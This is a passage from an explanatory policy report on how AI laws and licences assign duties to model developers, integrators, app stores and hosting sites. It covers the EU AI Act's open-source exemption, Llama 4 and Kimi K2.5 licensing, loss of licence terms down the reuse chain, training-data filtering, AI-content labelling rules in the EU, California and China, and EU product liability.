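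Users can often get an app's service in a browser instead. Apple recommends the "open Internet" to app makers who dislike its rules. In the EU, makers can also distribute iPhone apps through other marketplaces or their own websites after a more limited check by Apple. That check includes the rule on third-party AI but omits the ban on pornographic material and most of the rules on user-generated content. An app could therefore pass this check by naming its model supplier and still produce the pornographic pictures that Apple bans from its own store.

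Removing nudification apps from the stores still helps a student whose classmate would download one from a familiar store but would not seek out an obscure website. Apple also has some influence over websites that use its sign-in system, since withdrawing it would make them less convenient to use, though it would not shut them down. In April, Senator Ossoff's office asked Apple how many nudification services use the system and how many it has acted against.

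Apple's App Store and Google Play are very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, so they, like X, must assess and reduce the risks of their services. In October 2025 the Commission asked Apple and Google how they deal with nudification apps. The AI Act's new ban on such apps probably applies to their makers, not to the stores.

A reasonable duty for app stores would cover what they can check. They could search their listings for banned functions every month, test the apps they find, and repeat the tests on apps whose models run on remote servers. They could block ads and search suggestions for words like "nudify". When an app fails a test, they could tell the model's developer. A report from Apple about Uncensored AI might have led xAI to change the setting for every customer, whereas Matsushita could change it only for his own customers.

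## Open-weight models: who is responsible once the files are public

xAI runs its model on its own servers, so a complaint about one app could lead it to change a setting for every customer. A developer that has published its model's files cannot do the same for copies that run on other people's computers.

Once a model's files are public, the developer cannot see what people do with them. Meta cannot view the inputs or outputs of a downloaded Llama model unless somebody sends or publishes them, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. The developer can release a better version, but integrators who don't download it will keep using the old one. The developer also cannot withdraw copies. When OpenAI closed FoloToy's account, the toy maker lost access to the model, whereas a toy maker with the files on its own server would have kept it. Other people can also remove the developer's safeguards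 from the model.

When integrators run an open-weight model themselves, it stays the same until they change it, so test results remain valid for longer. They also don't have to send customers' conversations to the developer. But they lose the filters on the developer's servers and have to supply their own.

Companies can use an open-weight model without downloading it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms run Llama models on their servers and sell access, sometimes with their own terms. A toy maker that rents Llama this way, unlike one that downloads it, has a supplier that can monitor and close its account.

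### The open-source exemption

The EU AI Act exempts some developers of open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and preparing information for integrators (Article 53(2), in the European Commission's *Article 53*). Those outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and cooperate with the authorities.

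The European Commission says the exemption exists because open models benefit research and their public files already provide transparency. The files don't show what data the developer trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the duties on those two points still apply.

To qualify, the developer must publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer also can't charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if the only site that hosts the model shows paid advertisements, or if the developer collects users' personal data for anything except security. The developer may sell optional support.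 The licence may forbid specific uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and objective.

An integrator building an ordinary product still gets much of the information the developer would have had to supply without the exemption, because the published instructions must cover the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a product. The main loss is that the developer has no duty to keep that information up to date.

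Compliance is harder for high-risk products because Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier of a general-purpose model, even if the model is free and open-source. From December 2027, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a downloaded model may need an agreement with a developer that has never heard of it. If the developer is outside the EU and has no representative there, the company may struggle to find someone to sign.

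The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers must provide all the documentation and meet the Article 55 duties, several of which fit an open release badly. Protection against theft matters only until the developer publishes the files, and the developer learns of incidents only if other people report them. The Commission can order a developer to recall a model, but that would only end official downloads, and existing copies would keep working. The duties a developer performs before release therefore benefit the public most.

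Once a model's files are public, there may be no one responsible for an altered copy. Under the one-third compute test, most people who alter a model do not take on a provider's duties, even if they make it more dangerous. The original developer has duties but no access to the altered copy.

An integrator that believes a developer has broken the rules can file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify now that it can impose fines.

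### Llama 4 and a firm in Turin

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets people use, change and redistribute the models if they follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

Meta's licence and use policy for Llama pass several duties on to companies that build the model into their products. Integrators must tell end users about the known dangers of their AI system, and they must not use the model to produce fake reviews or to run critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate licence from Meta.

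The policy also withholds the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people living in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction does not apply to end users of a finished product. It covers both Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta describes as natively multimodal.

The licence almost certainly fails the Commission's test for the open-source exemption. The Commission lists a threshold based on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying term, and a licence that shuts out Europeans does not give access to everyone. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a post on an open-source forum, makes the same objections. If Meta is the model's provider, it therefore owes all four basic duties, but it has until August 2027 to meet them because it released Llama 4 before August 2025.

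If a firm in Turin finds a copy of Llama 4 online and uses it to build a chatbot that suggests repairs from customers' photographs of broken kettles, it risks a copyright claim, because Meta has given the firm no right to use the model.

The firm's position under the AI Act is less clear. Under the exclusion rule described earlier, the firm becomes the model's provider only if Meta has clearly and unequivocally kept Llama 4 off the EU market, including inside other companies' products. Meta has not done so, because the clause restricts only who may build with the model. Meta tells companies based outside the EU that they may sell products containing the models there, and that their European customers may use them. On this reading, Meta remains the provider of the model, and the Turin firm is the provider of the chatbot only.

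The Commission, which wrote the exclusion rule for models first supplied outside the EU, might disagree. It could decide that refusing a licence to every EU company counts as a clear exclusion for those companies. The Turin firm would then have to summarise training data it has never seen and couldn't rely on the open-source exemption.

| Company | Licence from Meta | Likely provider of Llama 4 under the AI Act |
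|---|---|---|
| Turin firm that builds the chatbot | None | Meta, or the firm if the Commission treats the clause as an exclusion |
| Boston firm that sells the same chatbot in Italy | Yes | Meta |
| Italian shop that buys the Boston firm's chatbot | Needs none | Meta |

The Boston firm may employ engineers in Milan to write the chatbot, but a separate Italian subsidiary may not take part. Meta's clause therefore does not make Italian customers safer, because they can use the same model through an American integrator. The Turin firm can ask Meta for permission, which Meta considers case by case, or use a text-only Llama model or another developer's model.

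Meta evidently enforces the clause at download in at least some cases. In *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, a blog post about the earlier Llama 3.2, Durner found that the model's pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, blocked downloads from the EU at Meta's request.

### Licence terms that get lost

The developer of an open model can pass on duties mainly through a licence, but the next user has to see it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often licence terms survive when models are reused. They collected the details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, then searched Python code on GitHub for 9,112 popular models. After checking that the code called the models, they had 136,375 software projects that together used 6,999 models.

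In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application (128,568 of 362,424), the application's licence conflicted with the model's, usually because it dropped the model's restrictions. Applications were least likely to keep licences written specifically for AI, which often forbid particular uses. Only 0.4% of the links from models with such licences led to an application with the same kind of licence.

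The headline figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were designed for conventional software. About 85% of the conflicts they found were permissively licensed applications that used a model with an AI licence. The researchers count these as conflicts because AI licences commonly require the original terms to accompany any application.

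That is a fair reading of the licences, but the breach may often be smaller in practice. Many applications contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face, not the model itself. The person who runs the application downloads the model from a page that displays its licence, so the programmer has not redistributed anything. Users are less likely to see the terms when a company offers the model through its own website.

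Most of the licence conflicts look like carelessness, because the application's author could have resolved 86.4% of them by choosing a different licence. The rest come from incompatible components, such as a model licensed only for non-commercial use inside a commercial product, where the integrator has to choose another model.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), by the same group, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. This is higher than the earlier study's 0.4%, but the later study covered only models that declare their training data, so the difference does not show an improvement. The licence for StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications built on it with an identifiable licence had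 dropped those terms.

The loss begins further up the chain. Of the chains, 62.3% passed through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. Legally, a missing licence means the owner has given no permission, but the next company often attaches a permissive label anyway. Jewitt and colleagues advise integrators to look up a model's training datasets before using it, and to treat missing information as a risk. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their datasets in a form that software can read, so integrators will often be unable to complete the lookup.

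Losing the licence label doesn't cancel the obligation, and the copyright owner can still sue, but owners rarely know whom to sue. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) describes how licences that restrict use spread with Llama 2, Google's Gemma and the Chinese DeepSeek models. It calls for tools to track whether people comply, including a public forum for complaints. Such tools could find public software that omits a licence, but not a company that quietly uses a model for forbidden surveillance on its own computers.

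Licence restrictions may still influence honest integrators. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. An integrator that sells a general assistant therefore has its own reason to exclude those uses in its terms, whether or not it has read the model's licence.

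### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A large integrator can also leave its customers unaware of where its model came from. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. Users noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

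Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, with one added condition. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* argues that Cursor is clearly over the threshold because it is valued at $29.3 billion. A valuation isn't revenue, but a company worth that much probably does earn $20 million a month. The article also mentions a partnership, so a separate agreement may have changed Cursor's obligations.

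Even if Cursor had fully complied with the licence, its customers would have learned only the model's name, because Moonshot did not require Cursor to pass on test results or known weaknesses. But a condition that requires only credit is probably compatible with the EU's open-source exemption, unlike Meta's threshold, because the Commission allows terms that ensure attribution.

Cursor's own statements suggest that its legal role had changed. According to eWeek, Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, attributed roughly a quarter of the total compute to Kimi K2.5 and the rest to Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as it took to train Kimi K2.5. The Commission normally treats a modifier as the provider of a new model when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so in the EU Cursor would have to document its own training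 and summarise the data it used.

Composer 2 may also have come close to the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a consultancy's article, states that the base model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, or fragment of text, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the base model would have taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵, slightly above the threshold. These inputs are too rough to establish whether it crossed the threshold, but they show how a company could start with an open model below it and end up with a provider's heaviest duties.

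Customers and Moonshot's engineers found the connection within days, because many programmers use Cursor and some of them can recognise a model. Far fewer experts would look closely at a toy or a shop's chatbot.

### Safeguards that last after release

Most of the safeguards discussed so far, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, depend on the developer's servers. A developer of an open model needs protection that stays in the files. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

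*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The researchers removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon, trained models on the rest, and compared them with models trained on everything. The filtered models did badly on tests of the dangerous knowledge but matched the others on general tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models remained resistant for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 3,000 books.

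Filtering the training data is a much sturdier safeguard than a usage policy, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. The result also holds only for the amount of retraining the researchers tried, and a well-funded group could do more. The same filter might work less well on a large model, which knows more to begin with and can work out missing facts for itself.

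Filtering training data also works better for some harms than others. Knowledge of how to make a biological weapon comes from a fairly small and recognisable body of text. Filtering cannot stop a chatbot from inventing a returns period, because that error does not come from any particular text. Sexual images fall in between, since a developer can remove them from the training data but medical and artistic users may need them.

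EU lawmakers have begun to expect such filtering. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) introduced the ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and its recitals list "data cleaning" first among the possible safeguards. The law firm Paul Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, reads the ban as covering general-purpose generative AI without reasonable safeguards, and advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritize filtering their training data.

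The ban does not exempt open-source systems, but the recitals soften what a provider must do when people get round its safeguards. Its corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals give open-source release as an example. A developer presumably need not correct copies it cannot reach, which makes the safeguards it chose before release matter more. But a developer that publishes only an image model's files may fall outside the ban, because the ban applies to AI systems.

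### What hosting sites can do

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is whoever uploads it to a repository, not the site that hosts it. But the host controls the page where users see the licence and download the files. The Llama 3.2 block shows that a host can apply a publisher's rule country by country, at least against people who don't look for another copy.

Hosting sites could set stricter documentation rules of their own. About 65% of the models and 75% of the datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence label, according to figures that Jewitt and colleagues cite. The site already has fields for the licence and training datasets, and it could refuse to list a popular model until the uploader had filled in both. Some uploaders would make false entries, as app makers do with privacy labels, but there would at least be a record of who made them.

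A host could also restore some of the control a developer loses on release. If people needed an account to download a model, the host could notify all of them when somebody found a serious fault. Nobody could fix or recall the downloaded copies remotely, but careful integrators would know that they had to update. Users would lose some privacy, and researchers in some countries may have good reasons not to give their names.

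Taking down a published file is less effective than taking down an app. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence label until the Danish Rights Alliance forced its withdrawal in 2023. By then several companies had trained models on it, and the withdrawal did not change those models. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026.

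Lawmakers have mostly left hosts alone, although California's labelling law gives hosting platforms a duty of their own.

### Developers, integrators or nobody

One argument that can be made for more duties on developers before release is that some users have no integrator above them. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, no app store, toy maker or cloud host is involved, so the only safeguards are those the developer left in the files. For grave and irreversible harms, such as help with a biological weapon, this argument seems decisive to the extent that filtering works. However, the AI Act requires developers to reduce risks only above the systemic-risk threshold, and compute is an imperfect guide to how much dangerous biological information a model contains.

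The case against such duties is strongest for small developers. A university group that publishes a modest model can't test it for every use, and it earns nothing from the products other people build. If publication brought open-ended liability, the group might keep the model private, while a large company could afford the legal costs.

Advocates of duties on integrators and hosts argue that responsibility should follow control, so the case for making a toy maker test its product applies here too. Open weights strengthen that case because no developer is filtering the conversations. A regulator can also find a company that sells a product more easily than it can find a volunteer who altered a file. But hosts can't see how anyone uses a model after downloading it, and strict rules on one site may drive uploaders to a site with no rules.

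Supporters of wide access argue that it improves safety because more people can examine a model, report its faults and fix them. Jewitt and colleagues could trace thousands of applications only because the models and the code were public. Outsiders could not do the same for most products built on a cloud API. For example, it was unclear which models were inside the toys. Access also protects integrators from a supplier that changes or withdraws its model without warning, and lets a hospital keep patients' data on its own machines.

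Whether these benefits outweigh the risks depends on what happens after somebody finds a fault. If a model gives wrong advice about using a kettle, a public report helps every integrator fix its product. A report that a model gives accurate advice about weapons helps integrators too, but people who want to misuse the model can also learn from it which files to keep.

A developer could offer a new model through a cloud API for several months before publishing the files. It would see how the model fails in real products while it could still correct the failures, and integrators would get a better-tested model. Researchers would have to wait longer for the files, however. API use would also not show what people can do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the developer would have to test for that itself before publishing.

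## Labelling laws: one duty placed on different companies in the EU, California and China

The EU, California and China all have laws on labelling AI-made content, which are meant to help people recognise it. The laws impose almost the same duty but assign it to different companies, which allows a comparison of different ways to divide the work. From January 2027, for example, California's law will place a duty on sites that host open models.

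Suppose a firm with ten employees sells a photo app that has 40,000 monthly users. The firm rents the app's image model from a large developer through a cloud API. A user asks the app for a realistic picture of a town's mayor asleep at a council meeting and posts it on a large social network, where many people take it for a photograph.

There are several ways to mark such a picture. One is a visible label, such as an icon in the corner. Another is metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. A digital signature can show whether somebody has tampered with the metadata. A screenshot contains none of the original's metadata, because it is a new file. A watermark is a change to the picture itself, too slight for people to notice, that software can detect, often even after somebody has cropped or compressed the picture.

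### The EU: the app's maker marks, and professional users label

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a system that generates images, video, audio or text to mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-made. For the picture of the mayor, the provider is the small firm. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place model developers outside Article 50 unless they also provide a system, though they encourage developers to build in marking. The firm may use the developer's watermark, but it must still be able to show that its own output complies. If the developer removed the watermark in an update, the firm would be in breach even though it had changed nothing.

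The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and Jarovsky notes that the grace period for older ones expired on 2 December. For a firm as small as the photo app's maker, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €60,000 if its annual turnover is €2 million.

The open-source exemption does not cover the marking duty. Anyone who releases a complete image generator under an open licence has the same duty as a company that sells one, but a developer that publishes only a model does not have this duty.

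Article 50(4) also requires deployers to visibly disclose that a deepfake is AI-made. The invisible mark does not meet this duty, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools. The picture of the mayor is a deepfake, so a newspaper or advertising agency that made it would have to label it. A private person would not, even when posting it on social media. The network has no duty under Article 50 either, because it only distributes what others made. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people see them. The Digital Services Act also suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks.

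In the most ordinary case, therefore, the picture of the mayor circulates with an invisible mark, and nobody has a clear duty to show viewers a label. This seems to be the largest weakness in how the EU divides the duty. There is good reason to exempt private users, since few people would want regulators to fine them over a joke, but that reason does not apply to the platform.

The guidelines are also relevant to the automatic changes to advertisements described earlier. An ad showing a real kettle in front of an AI-generated background is normally not a deepfake, so the shop need not label it. If the AI makes the kettle look better than it is, the ad becomes a deepfake. The deployer is whoever decides to use the AI and how. A company that commissions an agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By that reasoning, a retailer whose ad was altered by the platform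 without its consent can fairly argue that it is not the deployer, though the guidelines do not discuss that case.

The duty in Article 50(1) to let people know they are dealing with AI also covers makers of AI toys, since the Commission's examples include "robotic companion pets". Children must be able to understand the notice, and a sentence in the manual is not enough.

### What the code of practice asks for

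The Act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but does not specify a method. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) specifies methods for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories generally mark images, video and audio with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. They must also provide a free detection tool, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the tool is expensive to run.

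The small firm could get both the watermark and the detection tool from its developer. The code encourages developers to offer both at the level of the model, and lets them sign even though the legal duty is not theirs. This is probably the cheapest way for the firm to comply. It is much like a toy maker using a supplier's filter, except that a developer breaks no rule by not offering the watermark or the tool.

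Signatories must also use their terms or documentation to forbid deliberate removal of the metadata. For open-source releases, a note in the documentation is enough. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee what happens further down the chain. This part of the code sets no deadline for cutting off a customer who ignores the ban.

### How developers mark text

Text is harder to mark because it loses its metadata when copied. Under the code, free text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) should therefore carry a watermark. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), a Future of Life Institute newsletter, reports that Anthropic will watermark the text of future Claude models. Anthropic says the watermark adds no hidden characters and cannot be traced to a person or a chat.

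A watermark of this kind relies on the fact that a model writes one token at a time, choosing each from many candidates with different probabilities. In one well-known design, a secret key sorts the candidates into two halves at each step, and the system picks from the favoured half a little more often than it otherwise would. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

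The watermark is harder to detect in short texts because the number of favoured tokens varies by chance. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, give or take 7. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the count is 130, which would almost never happen by chance. In a 30-token message, the same watermark yields about 20 favoured tokens instead of 15, and about one ordinary message in twenty would reach 20 by chance. Anthropic's method may differ from this design, but any watermark based on word choice needs enough words to be detectable. Thorough rewriting also weakens it.

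Critics object that a system which influences word choice must write worse. Uuk cites Kalina Bontcheva's reply that quality suffers only in very short texts. Bontcheva co-chaired the drafting of the code and is defending her own work, but some designs support her reply. They leave each token's probability unchanged and alter only the source of randomness used to pick tokens, so the text is no worse on average.

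This kind of text watermark has to be added while the model is choosing words. An integrator that uses a model through a cloud API receives finished text, so it can't add the watermark itself, though it can watermark a finished picture. The AI Act therefore puts the duty to mark text on a company that often depends on its supplier to do the marking. If the supplier doesn't watermark its text, the integrator has to find another supplier or argue that marking is not technically feasible. A direct duty on developers that sell access to their models would fit the technology better.

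The shop's chatbot is mostly unaffected, because an answer about returning a kettle rarely reaches 150 words. The notice that they are talking to an AI is more useful to customers than a watermark. Customers might not be able to check for a watermark anyway, since signatories may restrict text detection to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, until it becomes more reliable.

### California: the developer marks, and contracts bind everyone else

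California instead started with the companies that produce AI systems. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), known as SB 942, regulates "covered providers", companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users and make it publicly accessible in the state. The law was due to start in January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it to 2 August, the day most of Article 50 began to apply.

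In California, a covered provider must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file its system creates. According to TechInformed, the disclosure contains, where feasible, the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. California does not require a mark on text.

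The photo app's maker is far below the million-user threshold, so its duties come from its contract. Under the statute, a covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the system able to include the disclosure. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer do this. The licensee must then stop using the system. If it does not, the state's Attorney General or a local government lawyer can ask a court to order it to stop and to award legal costs.

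This is the clearest example so far of a law that makes a developer police its customers. It requires the developer to use, by a deadline, the same power that OpenAI used when it closed FoloToy's account. The small firm also does not have to design a mark.

The statute's wording covers a licensee who modified the system so that it can't include the disclosures. This is narrower than the National Law Review's description of the trigger, which is knowing that a licensee "is not including the required disclosures". If the photo app's maker leaves the model alone but its software drops the metadata when users export a picture, the licensor could argue that the system can still include the disclosures. A watermark would survive the export, and the statute requires a disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove, where that is feasible.

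The developer also has to revoke the licence only if it knows about the change, and the clause on licences does not require it to check. A developer that never checks its customers' output is therefore unlikely to have to revoke anything. Orrick's *Navigating the California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a law firm's note, adds that the law is unclear on whether the provider is also in breach if a licensee stops only after the 96 hours have passed. Orrick advises providers to write the right to revoke into their contracts.

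In California, a covered provider faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted one violation a day, the penalty for a year would be about $1.8 million. The EU's maximum fine is far higher for a large developer, but the developer of the photo app's model has no duty under Article 50 for the app's pictures.

As ComplianceHub points out, the original California law placed the entire burden on developers. Assembly Bill 853 spreads it further, in stages:

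- From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data in what users post, meaning data about a file's origin. They must show users when the data reliably indicates AI, and must not knowingly strip it out. The duty applies to social networks, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users.
- From the same day, sites that offer generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer one that doesn't place the hidden disclosure.
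- From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users put a similar disclosure in genuine photographs.

The duty on hosting sites reaches some of the people the EU rules miss, those who download a model and run it at home. A host can check at upload whether a system adds the disclosure, but it can't stop a user from later deleting the code that adds it. The word "knowingly" also means that a host may not have to test what it lists. The rule is still worth having, because most people who download an image generator are unlikely to alter it, so their pictures will be marked by default.

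### China: a duty for every link

China's internet regulator and three other government bodies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and come with a mandatory technical standard.

The company that offers the AI service must add a visible label when the content could mislead people, for example when it imitates a real face or voice. It must also record the content's origin, including the company's own name or code, in the file's metadata. Watermarks are optional. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling it, and must keep records for at least six months.

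Platforms have to check the metadata of what people post. The notice they display depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata shows that the content is AI-made, the platform must say so.
- If it does not, but the user declares that the content is AI-made, the platform must say that it may be.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI.

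Before listing an app, app stores must ask its maker whether it generates content with AI and check the maker's labelling materials. Apple's and Google's own rules require less. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

The Measures have no separate rule for a developer that only supplies a model to another company. The photo app's maker clearly has the labelling duty, but its supplier shares that duty only if the supplier also counts as offering an AI service to the public.

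### The picture of the mayor under each law

The table assumes that the developer's own products have more than a million monthly users and the network more than two million.

| Participant | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No duty under Article 50 | Hidden disclosure, free detection tool, contract terms, revocation within 96 hours | No separate duty as a mere supplier |
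| Photo app's maker | Machine-readable mark and means of detection | Contract duty to keep the marking capability | Visible label and metadata |
| App store | None under Article 50 | None | Must check the app's labelling |
| Social network | None under Article 50; very large platforms must reduce risks under the DSA | From January 2027, must show provenance data and not strip it | Must check the file and add a notice |
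| Private user who posts it | None | None | Must declare that it is AI-made |

If everybody complies, readers in China see a notice next to the picture, and readers in California will see one from January. Readers in the EU may see none unless the network chooses to show the mark.

If another user posts a screenshot of the picture, the metadata is gone. The invisible watermark may survive, but a platform that looks only for standard metadata will miss it. Only the Chinese platform then has a specific duty to look for other signs, and it has to guess from them whether the picture is AI-generated.

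Platforms that guess whether unmarked pictures are AI-made can wrongly flag genuine ones. Suppose a platform's software examines 1,000 unmarked pictures, of which 50 are AI-made, and that it catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of genuine photographs. It flags 40 AI-made pictures and about 48 genuine ones, so more than half of the notices are wrong. A local reporter whose real photograph appears under a notice of suspected AI has a serious complaint. California's rule avoids this by relying on data that reliably indicates AI, but it misses every picture that has lost that data.

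China's approach also gives the state a record of which service made a picture, and sometimes of who requested it without a label. Because the Chinese authorities punish political satire, this may harm the person who made the picture of the mayor more than it helps the people who see it. The European Commission, by contrast, tells providers that their marks should not contain information about the content's creator.

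### What companies and platforms have done so far

In 2025 Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig audited 50 of the most widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% and visible labelling of deepfakes in 18%. The EU duties had not yet started, so marking and labelling were voluntary. The low rates are a good reason to doubt that the Commission's encouragement of model developers and platforms will be enough on its own.

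Tests of platforms gave similar results. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its provenance metadata intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put that notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that several large platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 AI-made posts it had put on them. The Post's single video is weak evidence of how often each platform fails, but Indicator's larger test also found frequent failures.

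Since then, far more companies have committed to marking. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Black Forest Labs, whose image models many other companies use, has also signed. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list. They may comply in another way, but will have to show regulators how. Signatories have only promised to comply, and the grace period for older systems ended too recently for anyone to have measured the results.

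Detection remains scattered, and if each company's tool recognises only its own marks, someone who doubts an image must first guess which model made it. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) mentions a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI. Google has gone further and, according to Massin (2026), is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI to promote trust across platforms. A shared tool would help integrators most, because a small firm could then offer its users one detector they already know.

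Platforms have a commercial reason not to display marks. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know something is AI-generated. A developer loses little by adding an invisible watermark, but a platform that tells users about it may lose viewers. From January the same platforms will have to show provenance data in California, while Article 50 will still not require this in the EU. Researchers could post identical marked pictures in both places to see how much of the difference in labelling comes from the law.

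## Product liability: when the model counts as a component

Product liability law lets people injured by defective physical goods seek compensation. If a kettle scalds its owner because the thermostat failed, the owner can sue the kettle's maker without proving that it was careless. If the thermostat itself was defective, the owner can usually sue the thermostat's maker as well. The maker of a component that wasn't defective normally isn't liable, but American law makes an exception if the maker took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product and so helped to cause the defect.

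If a model counts as a component, an injured person can sue its developer directly, like the maker of any other component. From 9 December 2026, EU law treats software as a product, and a model embedded in a product will very likely count as a component. American courts are still working out whether software is a product and whether a model inside one is a component.

### What the new EU rules cover

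The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A component is anything, tangible or not, that is built into a product or connected with it. This includes a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as a voice assistant. The model that lets a teddy bear talk is therefore very probably a component of the bear.

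The Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. The customer who was told the wrong returns period for her kettle has no claim under these rules, and neither does a rejected job applicant or a doctor defamed by a search summary.

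A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behaviour of children, and the needs of the product's intended users. A warning cannot make a dangerous product safe, so a note that "AI can make mistakes" would not excuse a toy that teaches a five-year-old to light a match. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

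Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge of the time. That defence may help with a new kind of failure, but hardly when a model makes something up, since that fault is well known.

### Which countries have adopted them

The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers long disputed whether those covered software. A substantial modification creates a new product, even if made through an update. An app maker that replaces the model inside an old app could therefore unintentionally bring the app under the new rules.

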